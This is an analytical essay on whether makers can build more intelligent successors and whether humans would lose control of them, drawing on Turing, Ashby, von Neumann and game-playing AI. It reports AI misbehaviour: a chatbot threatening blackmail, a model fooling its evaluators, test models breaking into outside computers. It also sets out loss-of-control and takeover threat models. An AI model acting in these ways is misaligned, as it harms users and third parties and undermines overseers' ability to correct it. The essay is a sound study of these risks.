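# Can a less intelligent maker build a more intelligent successor, and would humans become its slaves?

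## What exactly is being asked?

The worry about machines that outgrow their makers is older than the electronic computer. In the usual story, engineers build a machine more intelligent than themselves. Because it is better at engineering than they are, it builds a better machine, which builds a better one again. Eventually the engineers can no longer follow what the newest machine is doing. In the gloomiest version, the machines take charge and humans become their slaves. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes one of the two common doomsday scenarios in almost these terms, with a self-improving AI that "controls people instead of vice versa".

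The story combines four separate claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

1. Creation: a maker can build a successor more intelligent than itself.
2. Chain: each successor can build a better one in its turn.
3. Control: the first maker cannot direct, correct or stop the later successors.
4. Servitude: humans become the slaves of the machines.

(Claim 3 is a claim that control fails, so whoever accepts it thinks that humans lose control.)

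A chess program can beat everyone who worked on it and still be unable to write a program of any kind, so Claim 1 holds for chess but Claim 2 does not. Engineers have used existing computers to help design faster chips for decades, which is a chain of sorts, though people still do much of the work. Those engineers decide what the factory makes and can shut the machines down, so a chain can continue without Claim 3 being true. A country could hand its power grid over to AI systems so completely that after twenty years nobody remembers how to run it by hand. Its people would have lost control of the grid, but Claim 4 would be false as long as none of them worked for the software or took orders from it.

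The later claims can also be true without the earlier ones. A single system that nobody could stop would make Claim 3 true even if no chain of successors had led to it. And a government whose AI systems obeyed it perfectly could use them to subdue its own population. People would then be unfree under other people, while the machines remained under human control. ABC News lists a similar case, AI in the hands of a rogue state or a criminal group, as the other common doomsday scenario.

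Separating the claims also helps in estimating how likely the whole story is. Its probability is that of Claim 1, times that of Claim 2 given Claim 1, and so on. Someone who thinks each of the four claims is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole story at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but a person can find every claim plausible and still be right to doubt the whole story.

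### The terms

Intelligence, in all four claims, means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. The definition leaves out consciousness and feeling, since a system might outperform people without either. Researchers dispute whether such a broad ability falls on a single scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the abilities of AI systems as "jagged". No single measure captures abilities this uneven. In July 2025, for example, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, while leading systems of that year still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

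So "more intelligent than its maker" has a clear meaning only when a system outdoes its maker at nearly everything. But the argument may not require that. Claim 2 depends on skill at building AI, and Claim 3 on a handful of other skills. Bengio and colleagues include among these acting on long plans, deceiving people, persuading them, evading monitoring, and copying oneself to other computers. A system could be strong in all of these and still be bad at other tasks, such as housework.

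A maker is whoever or whatever builds a system: a person, a company, another machine, or an evolutionary process such as the one that produced humans. A successor is a system that a maker builds to be more capable than the maker or than the system before it. A system can surpass the one before it without surpassing its maker. A company can release a better model every year for a long time before any of them is more capable than the company's own engineers. The answer also depends on who counts as the maker. Thousands of people contribute to a leading model, and a machine that surpassed each of them individually might still be less capable than all of them working together.

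Control is the power to direct, correct or stop a system, whether or not the system cooperates. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) rightly points out that much of the literature discusses how humans might lose control without defining what they would be losing. Definitions of the loss also differ in strictness. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists alongside other definitions, describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the system must operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to getting control back. If a system ignored a stop command but its operators switched it off the next day, the incident would arguably meet the European definition but certainly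 not the stricter one. The question of who ends up in charge requires the stricter definition, because a lapse that people can repair does not determine the outcome. The word "anyone" also matters, because if thieves stole a model and ran it for their own purposes, its first maker would have lost control but the thieves would have gained it.

People can lose control in two ways. In what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes as passive loss, they hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing the same or because they have come to trust the results. The imaginary power grid is an example. In active loss, the systems themselves evade or oppose human oversight. The paper assesses only unintended active loss in which a system seeks power, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is much harder to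 recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. That is reasonable for a study of the worst case, but passive loss also satisfies Claim 3 if the decisions cannot be taken back.

A system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines the opposite, misalignment, as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They note that the humans may be the developers, the users, a particular community or society at large. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot produced a message threatening a user with blackmail and exposure, which nobody had intended.

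Alignment is different from control. A misaligned system is under control if its operators can always switch it off. A system that nobody could switch off would be out of control, but it might never do any harm if it were perfectly aligned. Claim 3 could therefore be true and the outcome still good if the later systems in a chain were reliably aligned, though people would have no remedy if they were wrong about the alignment.

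### How people make a model

Developers of current AI do not write out the instructions it follows, so they do not necessarily know what it will do. A current model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they do not. The reward sometimes depends on human ratings and sometimes on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. They alternate testing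 and further training until the results meet their specification. Many then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, which turns it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions.

People choose the data, the rewards and the tests, but nobody writes the behaviour line by line. It comes out of the training process, and it can differ from what the developers intended even when they chose the reward carefully. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training. In another experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without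 making it right more often.

These small laboratory cases show that people can build a system without understanding what they have built, but they show nothing about machines more intelligent than people. The finding supports Claim 1, because people don't need to be able to spell out a skill to produce it by training. It also weakens the argument that Claim 3 is false because we make the machines.

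### Turing's version

In the 1951 BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the British mathematician Alan Turing compared programming a machine to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about the same time, he proposed that a schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the machine's workings should educate it, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. When faced with a choice, the machine would look up what it had done in similar situations and whether the outcome had been good or bad, a method that clearly resembles reinforcement learning.

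Turing gave the "heretical" talk on *The '51 Society*, a radio programme from Manchester. People now remember it for the forecast in its last paragraph. Assuming for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible, he thought that "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*.

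The passage supports less of the four claims than its fame suggests. It asserts Claim 1. It also says that the machines would improve by conversing with each other, but this falls short of Claim 2. The argument that machines would design better machines came from the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. The talk offers little support for the loss of control beyond the word "therefore". Even if machines are more able than people, live long and can converse with each other, it does not follow that they would take control, unless one also supposes that they want it or that people let them have it. Turing himself allowed that Claim 1 could hold without Claim 3. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he imagined people keeping more intelligent machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments, and said that even so we would feel greatly humbled.

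Neither talk mentions human servitude, unless one reads it into the reference to Butler. Newspapers of the late 1940s did warn of it. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) collects some of their warnings, including that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs".

Scholars dispute how seriously Turing meant his forecast. Copeland dismissed it in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot read it as gentle mockery of people's fear of machines, with a serious edge. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) argues that Turing was satirising intellectuals in positions of power, who prized thinking as the mark of their own superiority. On this reading, Turing rather looked forward to machines that would do to professors what earlier machines had done to manual workers, and so spread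 power more evenly. A lecture Turing gave in 1947 supports Gonçalves well. He said that the builders of computers meant to treat the machines "as slaves", giving them only jobs that someone had thought out in detail, and asked whether this must always be so. He also predicted that the "masters" who planned the machines' work would protect their own jobs with "well chosen gibberish".

Gonçalves also holds that Turing was sincere about the possibility of such machines, and the texts support this. An Oxford University Press article leans the other way, stressing that Turing called the prospect of machines superseding humans "remote". But Turing's full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that the prospect could certainly give us anxiety. The article also takes his mention of Butler's novel *Erewhon* as a sign that he was joking when he said that the pig or the rat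 might supersede us too, but he mentioned the novel in one talk and the animals in the other. Gonçalves finds the same line of argument in Turing's writings and statements every year from 1947 to 1951, which makes it less likely that it was merely a joke. Most likely, Turing meant the part about machines outstripping us and was partly teasing his audience with the part about control. ABC News reports the part about control as a plain prediction, and people who cite Turing as an authority for Claim 3 should probably be more careful.

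For decades the answer had little practical importance. That changed in 2026. AI systems were already doing part of the work of building their successors, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, disclosed that models under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some of the guardrails. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. ABC News reports that he warned a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

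## Can a maker build something more intelligent than itself?

Many people reject Claim 1 as impossible before looking at any particular machine. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, the extra intelligence has to come from somewhere, and it apparently cannot come from people who lack it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly describes this intuition in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*. He notes that most things people make do fall short of their makers. Puppets cannot breathe, for example, and statues do not reproduce. If the intuition is right, the argument fails at its first step, however good computers become.

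### The case against

The French philosopher René Descartes stated the intuition in its most general form in the third of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He held that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, because otherwise part of the effect would come from nothing. A stone, for example, can begin to exist only if its cause already contains everything in the stone, in the same form or a higher one. Descartes used this principle to argue for the existence of God. He found in himself the idea of an infinite being, and concluded that an infinite being must have produced it because a finite being like himself could not. Applied to machines, the principle would mean that any intelligence in a machine must first have been in its maker.

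Defenders of the design argument for God's existence reason in a similar way. They infer a capable designer from the intricacy of living things, or of the whole universe. Their opponents often share the assumption that a designer must match the design. *The “who designed the designer?” objection to design arguments* collects several examples. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that any God capable of designing the machinery of DNA must have been at least as complex and organised as that machinery, and so would need explaining too. The philosopher Colin McGinn concluded that God would need a super-God to create him, who would need a super-super-God, and so on without end.

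The paper argues that this objection confuses two meanings of "complex", since a mind can be highly advanced without having many parts. The distinction also applies outside theology. A pocket calculator has far fewer parts than a brain but is much better at arithmetic. So even if a maker had to be at least as intricate as the thing it makes, it would not follow that the maker had to be at least as able.

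Other objections concern computers in particular. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. A century later, critics of thinking machines made a similar objection, that a machine's intelligence merely reflects that of the person who made it.

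In its strongest form, the argument that makers cannot build something more intelligent than themselves rests on two premises. The first is that everything a machine does follows from how its makers built it, and the second is that makers can build in only what they understand. If both are true, a machine can be faster and more patient than its makers, but not more intelligent.

The second step is flawed because understanding a procedure is different from knowing where it leads. A programmer can write correct instructions for multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers, though she would almost certainly make a mistake doing it by hand. Lovelace's remark is true of this program, since the machine does exactly what the programmer ordered, but it is still better at the task than she is. Developers who train a neural network, by contrast, do not write the instructions it follows.

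In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing answered the objection that a machine's intelligence merely reflects its maker's. He compared this view to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. A teacher would be pleased that the lessons had worked, but would not claim the discoveries unless they had been part of the lessons. The comparison holds in part, because pupils apply the methods and habits they are taught to problems the teacher has never seen. But engineers make the whole machine, whereas a teacher does not make the pupil's brain. A critic can therefore accept everything Turing said about pupils and deny that a machine could ever be one. Answering this critic requires describing a mechanism by which a machine could come to know something its maker did not put in.

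Descartes left room for such a mechanism. His principle covers the total cause of a thing, which may include much more than the person who built it. Some of his first critics, writing when spontaneous generation was still a respectable theory, objected that flies and plants come from sun, rain and earth, which have no life in them. He answered that either the animals had no perfection that lifeless matter lacked, or the sun, rain and earth were not their whole cause. An engineer can give the second answer too. If a machine learns from games, books or experiments, these are also among its causes, and the engineer does not need to contain everything they contribute.

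It is also doubtful that the principle ranks engineers above their machines. Descartes recognised only a few degrees of reality, with an infinite being at the top, finite things below it, and the properties of finite things at the bottom. A person and a machine are both finite, so the principle, taken literally, has no bearing on which of them is better at a task such as chess.

### Ashby's chess player

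In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a mechanism by which a machine could surpass its maker. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He first conceded to critics that a machine that follows its designer's judgement will share his blind spots. Suppose that a mediocre player builds a chess machine and gives it rules for choosing moves, based on his own understanding of the game. The rules will exclude moves that look bad to him, and some of those will be the best available, since failing to recognise such moves is part of what makes him mediocre.

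Ashby therefore took the choice of candidates away from the designer. The machine gets them from a random source, so the designer's opinions about chess don't exclude any. Most are bad, but a few are better than anything the designer would have thought of. The machine tries them in games, keeps those that win and drops those that lose. The designer needs to know only the rules, including how to tell who has won. After enough games, the results have shaped the machine's play more than the designer's opinions have, so it need not stay at his level.

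The engineers Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner objected that randomness adds no information. That is correct, but Ashby did not rely on randomness alone. Nobody can tell from a random list of a million strategies which ones are good. That information comes from the results of testing them. In a knockout tournament between 1,048,576 random strategies, if we assume for simplicity that the better strategy always wins, each round halves the field, so one strategy is left after twenty rounds. Picking one strategy out of 1,048,576 takes exactly 20 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. All 20 bits came from playing the games, more than a million of them, and none came from the random source or the designer.

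Roger Conant, who edited Ashby's papers, summarises the conclusion in his introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. A machine that can use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer put into it. Its true designer is both the person who built it and the environment that sends it information. Descartes said something very similar about the sun and the rain.

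The same chapter reprints *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), in which Ashby extended the idea from chess to problem-solving in general. He thought that geniuses are distinguished by knowing which ideas to throw away, and that people are wrong to admire them for having new ideas, which are easy to generate. By his calculation, if one reads the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as a binary code, one cubic centimetre of air produces a given short equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, along with an immense amount of rubbish. On this view, intelligence is mainly selection, and building a machine more intelligent than oneself means building one that selects better.

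Ashby compared selection to mechanical power to show that a machine can do more selecting than its maker did. A stoker with a shovel can keep a whole factory running, because he uses a little energy to lift coal into a furnace and the coal releases much more. This breaks no law of physics, but a medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys could have "proved" that no machine would ever amplify a man's strength, since a machine gives out no more work than someone puts into it. Designers can amplify selection in a similar way by selecting the thing that will do the selecting, as a company's directors do when they appoint a personnel manager who then chooses all the other staff.

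In another of Ashby's examples, a one-bit selection leads to a 15.6-bit selection. Someone who needs a plumber knows two, Brown and Green, and decides on Green, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits.

The example shows that the amount of selection can exceed what the first person put in. It also shows why this amount is a poor measure of intelligence, since looking up a number in a directory involves more selection than choosing between two plumbers but can be easier. Ashby had removed an argument that a more intelligent machine was impossible, but he had not shown how to build one.

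Ashby had, however, built a machine that found solutions he had not foreseen. The homeostat consisted of four connected boxes of components, each affecting the others, with four needles that were supposed to rest at the centre. If the needles drifted, the machine changed its internal settings according to a table of random numbers until they stayed at the centre. There were about 300,000 possible combinations of settings, and Ashby did not work out in advance which ones would succeed. The homeostat was not intelligent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a machine can select only what its designer has already selected.

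Search could still take too long to be practical. If a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possible settings each, trying every combination would take 10^2000 trials, and even a machine that made a million trials every microsecond could try only a tiny fraction of them. If the components can be set one at a time, the number of trials falls to 100,000, which at one a second takes a little over a day. Ashby expected most real problems to lie between these extremes, because their parts are partly independent, small changes usually have small effects, and people already know something about where to look. He could not say where any particular problem would lie. His answer shows that search is sometimes practical, but not whether it is practical for something as hard as designing a mind.

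The machine also needs a test of success that its maker can supply. In chess, the rules provide one. Ashby's more ambitious example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and no family living on less than £500 a year. In the basic design, the machine was connected to the real economy and rejected one state of it after another until it found one that met the conditions, so people would have had to live through the rejected states. Ashby went on to recommend searching in a model instead, as the astronomers Leverrier and Adams had done when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. The answer can then be only as good as the model, and the maker has to judge whether the model is good. A less intelligent maker can exceed its own limits this way only where it can recognise a good result that it could not have found.

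### Von Neumann's machines that build machines

Ashby's machine improves its play, but it does not build anything. The mathematician John von Neumann considered the harder case of machines that build other machines in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He noticed that two opposite statements seemed obvious to him, depending on whether he was thinking about factories or living things. The first was that complication always declines from maker to product, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it plus instructions for building it. The second was that complication can grow, because today's organisms descend from much simpler ones that could not possibly have contained a description of their descendants.

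He used "complication" to mean the difficulty and intricacy of what an object can do, not the number of its parts. He admitted that the idea was vague and that nobody knew how to measure it.

Barry McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) reconstructs the problem using a graph with a point for every possible machine and an arrow from each machine to every machine it can build. If the factory intuition is right, every arrow leads to a less complicated machine, so machines become simpler with each generation. Von Neumann had to show that the graph also contains paths from simpler machines to more complicated ones.

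His solution has three working parts and a tape.

- A is a general constructor. Given a tape that describes any machine X, written φ(X), it gathers parts from its surroundings and builds X.
- B is a copier. Given any tape, it makes further copies of it without interpreting what is on it.
- C is a controller, which switches A and B on in the right order and attaches a copy of the tape to the finished machine.

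Von Neumann pointed out that A and B alone do not refute the factory intuition. A can build X only if given a full description of it, and on any reasonable measure that description is as complicated as X. B only copies a description, and two copies of something are not of a higher order than one.

Now let X be the machine A + B + C. The machine starts with a tape describing it, φ(A + B + C). B copies the tape, A builds a new A + B + C from one of the copies, and C attaches another copy to the new machine. The new machine has the same parts, tape and abilities as its maker, so a machine does not always build something simpler than itself. Von Neumann explained that this is not circular, because he defined A, B and C to work for any X before he chose A + B + C as X.

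The next step gets from copying to growth. Add a further part, D, which can be anything at all, and describe it on the tape along with the rest. The machine will then reproduce itself complete with D. If some accident changes the description of D on the tape to that of a different part, D′, then the next machine will have D′ instead, and so will all of its descendants:

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) → (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′)

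If D′ can do more than D, the machine has built something more capable than itself. Only a change to the tape has this effect. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) explains that a change in the machine's body dies with the machine, because the machine builds its offspring from the description on the tape. Changes to the description of A, B or C usually leave the next generation sterile, but D can vary freely. In McMullin's terms, all the machines with the same A, B and C and a different D belong to one connected region of the graph. A series of changes to the tape can lead from the simplest of them to the most complicated, and every machine along the way can reproduce.

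Cells also use a description in two ways, reading it to build proteins and copying it for the next generation. Von Neumann worked out his scheme several years before anybody knew the structure of DNA. He wanted to know what a machine needs in order to evolve. Rocha stresses that self-reproduction was never the point, since crystals reproduce their own form without becoming any more complicated. Von Neumann concluded that machines with fewer than a certain number of parts, which he guessed was in the millions, can build only simpler machines. Above that threshold, they can build machines more complicated than themselves, and the process can become "explosive".

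Von Neumann proved that growth in complexity is possible, since no general law requires a machine to be more complicated than whatever it builds. He did not prove that such growth will happen. In his scheme the changes to the tape are random, most of them are harmful, and nothing in the machine itself favours a better D over a worse one. Growth also needs some form of selection, such as Ashby's, and machines that can survive small changes. Rocha concedes that the versions people have run on computers are brittle, though he blames the programming languages and not the theory. Von Neumann meant to address whether machines could evolve towards greater efficiency, but found that he could not state the question precisely because nobody had a good definition of efficiency.

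Complication is also not the same thing as intelligence. If D′ were D with a thousand useless levers attached, it would have more parts but be no better at anything. Von Neumann's own definition, in terms of what a machine can do, comes closer to intelligence, but he could not make it exact. So his result removes the best mechanical argument against Claim 1, but showing that the claim is true of intelligence in particular requires further evidence.

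### The information objection

A critic can restate the factory intuition as a question that von Neumann's tape does not resolve: if nothing outside the machine supplies a new description, can the machine produce one that contains more than the machine itself did at the start?

The answer to one precise version of this question is no. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million ones has a very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could exploit.

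Now take any program p that receives no input, and suppose that it prints the string x. Since p is itself a program that prints x, the shortest program that does so cannot be longer than p. In symbols,

K(x) ≤ |p| + c

where K(x) is the complexity of x, |p| is the length of p, and c is a constant that allows for translation if somebody wrote p in another language. So a program without input cannot print anything much more complex than itself. If one thinks of the maker as a program and of the blueprint for its successor as the string, this is a little like Descartes' principle with a proof attached.

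The theorem is sound, but it does not limit intelligence, and there are two separate reasons for this. One is that makers and machines do have input. If the program also reads some data d, the limit becomes

K(x) ≤ |p| + |d| + c

and the data may be vastly longer than the program. The code that trains a current model is tiny next to its training data. The finished weights can therefore contain an enormous amount that was never in the code or in the heads of the people who wrote it. People are not closed programs either. They have been taking in information since before they were born, and can look things up.

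The other reason is that Kolmogorov complexity does not measure ability. The million coin tosses have close to the highest complexity possible for a string of that length, but they are useless. A short program, by contrast, can be extremely capable. A few pages of code could describe a perfect chess player. The program would follow every possible line of play to the end of the game, work backwards from the results, and choose a move that leads to the best outcome it can force. No human could beat it. No computer could finish the calculation, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. A poor player and a perfect one can therefore have equally complex programs and differ only in how much computation they do.

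Ashby's machine gets information about chess from outside if it learns by playing against a person. If it plays only against itself, everything it finds out was already implicit in the rules, and by Kolmogorov's measure it gains almost no information beyond the random numbers it started with. It may still become far better at chess than its designer, because it has the result of a long calculation that he could never have done in his head.

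The objection keeps some force where neither reason applies. A maker cut off from the world cannot deduce facts that do not follow from what it already knows. For example, it cannot work out tomorrow's weather in Manchester if it has never received a measurement. A chain of successors without new data would have the same limit on its knowledge of particular facts, but this would not prevent each machine from reasoning better than the last.

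### Evolution

The arguments so far show only that nothing rules out Claim 1. Evolution is an actual case of a maker with no intelligence producing intelligent beings. Natural selection has no goals and no foresight. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the variations. Over about four billion years, this process has led from single cells to people who can do mathematics. Ashby noted that it closely resembles his own machine, with mutation as the random source and survival as the test.

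Creationists and defenders of intelligent design deny that this happened. They believe a greater intelligence was behind the process from the start, so humans don't break the rule that makers surpass what they make. As The Technium puts it, the greater only seems to come from the lesser and actually "leaks out of the Greatest".

Advocates of intelligent design have offered two main arguments. The biochemist Michael Behe argues that some structures in cells are irreducibly complex, meaning they stop working if any part is missing. He says such a structure could not have arisen one part at a time, because the incomplete versions would have been useless. Most biologists reply that incomplete versions may have had a different use, and that a part that was only helpful at first can become indispensable as other parts adapt to it. The mathematician William Dembski argues that selection cannot create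 information. He says that if an evolutionary search does better than chance, the information must already have been present in whatever favors the good variants, and he attributes it ultimately to a designer.

The evidence from fossils, anatomy and genetics is overwhelmingly against Dembski and Behe on the history of life. But even if Dembski were right about information, little would follow for Claim 1. He would have shown that the environment contains information that selection can transfer to organisms. Engineers have access to the same environment and can let their machines learn from it, so the information is available to a maker who does not have it yet, whoever put it there. Behe leaves the identity of the designer open, and his candidates include time travellers and aliens from Alpha Centauri. If aliens designed us, something must have produced the aliens, and unless the explanation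 is eventually supernatural, an unintelligent process must at some point have produced an intelligent being.

Rejecting evolution would only remove the best example of Claim 1. To refute the claim, one would need a reason why nothing can ever surpass its maker, and the reasons above fail.

For those who accept evolution, it shows that intelligence can come from something less intelligent, but it is weak evidence of how easy this is. People can ask the question only on a planet where evolution produced intelligent beings, so they would observe a success even if the odds had been a billion to one against it. Evolution also had billions of years and a planet full of organisms. Engineers have much less of both, though they can aim at a goal and copy what already works.

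Most importantly, evolution shows that humans can be produced, but Claim 1 concerns something more intelligent than humans. Kelly observes that a frog cannot design a mind better than its own, and a chimpanzee probably cannot either. People assume they are above the necessary threshold because they can imagine a greater mind, he argues, but imagining one is much easier than making one. At the time, he called the evidence that humans could succeed "negative and bleak". Later machines have made that assessment out of date, but he is right that whether humans are above the threshold is an empirical question, which no argument from principle can settle either way.

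There is no sign that human intelligence is the highest physically possible. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners survive and have children, under tight limits on energy and on the size of a baby's head. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best brain under those conditions were also the most intelligent system possible.

### How a lesser maker can do it

These arguments suggest several ways for a maker to build something more intelligent than itself. One is Ashby's method of search and selection, in which the maker sets up a source of candidates and a test, and accepts whatever passes. This works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with a chess result, a mathematical proof, or a program that either runs or crashes. It works badly where the machine can fool the maker, as happened with the model that learned to convince its evaluators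 without being right more often.

A maker can also let the machine learn from the world, as parents do with their children. Von Neumann remarked that a gene probably contains only "a few cues for a few alternatives", rather than a full description of the person who will come from it. The rest comes from the body in which the gene acts, and later from what the child sees, hears and tries. Engineers can likewise build a learner without knowing what it will learn. Its experience limits what it can learn. A machine that learns only from what people have written has no direct access to what nobody has written down, although it may combine written facts in new ways.

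A maker may sometimes be able to build something more intelligent than itself by adding speed and scale, without any new idea. Von Neumann roughly compared the brain with the computers of 1949. He estimated that the brain had about a million times as many components as the largest computers, but that each computer component was about 5,000 times faster, so the brain could do about 200 times as much in an hour. He thought this comparison still overstated the computer's relative ability, because the number of connections between components grows with the square of their number, and because some tasks are impossible below a certain size. The numbers are long out of date, but the reasoning shows why makers who understand how to build a small system may build a large one with abilities they don't understand. It doesn't show that this will always happen, since a wrong method still gives a wrong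 answer when it runs faster.

Finally, a machine can combine the abilities of many makers. Suppose ten specialists, each the best in the world in one field, teach a machine everything they know. The machine now equals the best human in each of the ten fields. It is more able than any one specialist, because it outperforms each of them in the other nine fields. A machine can get this far without discovering anything new, and much of what impresses people about language models probably comes from combining human abilities in this way. The machine would not be more able than the ten specialists working together. To surpass the group, it would have to find something that none of them could teach it, through search, its own experience, or thinking for longer than they can.

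## Where have machines already surpassed the people who made them?

Computers were better than their makers at arithmetic from the start, but a learning program is better evidence for Claim 1 because it can learn to play a game well in ways its author never programmed. Since 2026, AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. These cases differ in where the extra ability came from, which affects how strongly they support the claim.

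### Samuel's checkers program

The IBM engineer Arthur Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play checkers better than the person who had programmed it.

The program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it could reach a score. Apart from a fixed term for having more pieces than the opponent, the score was a weighted sum:

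score = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each t measures a feature of the position, such as how freely a side can move, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. Samuel supplied 38 possible features, and the program used 16 at a time. He did not set the weights or even specify which features were good and which were bad.

The program found the weights by comparing its own scores. If it scored a position at 5 and a move later, after looking further ahead, arrived at 12, the original score was probably too low. The program then gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour and less to those that had counted against it. With practice, its quick score for a position came closer to the one it would reach by looking further ahead.

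The program practised against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha changed its weights during a game. If Alpha won, Beta adopted the new weights. If Alpha kept losing, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's weights in case it had got stuck. The program played extremely badly at the start of its first series of 28 games. Some fairly good amateurs who played it in the third quarter of the series found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player.

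This is weaker than the claim that the program surpassed its programmer. Samuel was in a good position to know whether it had, but the body of the paper reports no match between them, and a program can play better than average without playing better than its author. In a follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II-Recent Progress*, he conceded that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters.

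The program also depended on Samuel for its ideas. He wanted it to invent its own features but found no satisfactory way to make it do so. If it surpassed him, it was at weighing considerations he had thought of. He chose its aim too. He pointed out that if he had reversed the sign of the term for extra pieces, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which the object is to lose one's pieces, and would have kept getting better at it.

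### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without being given a list of features. An earlier program, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Researchers first taught the earlier versions to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had them play against themselves (Quanta Magazine, 2017). AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation and started with the rules and random moves.

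The program learned by playing both sides of a game. For each position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search then used this output to explore how the game might continue, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. When the game ended, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves chosen by the search and the result of the game, so the next search started from better predictions and found even better moves. The method resembles Ashby's chess player on an enormous scale, except that the candidate moves soon stop being random.

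*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, according to ZME Science, and after 40 days it beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger successor to the original, by 89 games to 11. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who concluded that systems of this type can do much better than those that rely on human expertise.

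This is much stronger evidence than Samuel's. The program surpassed its designers and everything people had learned about Go in thousands of years of play. According to Quanta Magazine, it found strategies that no human player had discovered. It cannot have put these together from human games, because it was not given any.

But Go suits this method unusually well, because its rules provide the test of success that Ashby's machine needed, and a computer can play millions of games without acting in the real world. Nobody can run a hospital or conduct foreign policy five million times to see what works. Playing Go was also AlphaGo Zero's only skill.

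### Chess models that beat their teachers

Language models mostly start by imitating people, so it is less obvious how they could surpass those people. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with chess. The researchers trained models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models never saw a board and were not given the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then measured each model's strength in 300 games against a standard chess program.

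The model trained only on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 per cent, so this model was far better than anyone it had learned from. A second model, trained on players rated up to 1300, reached about 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

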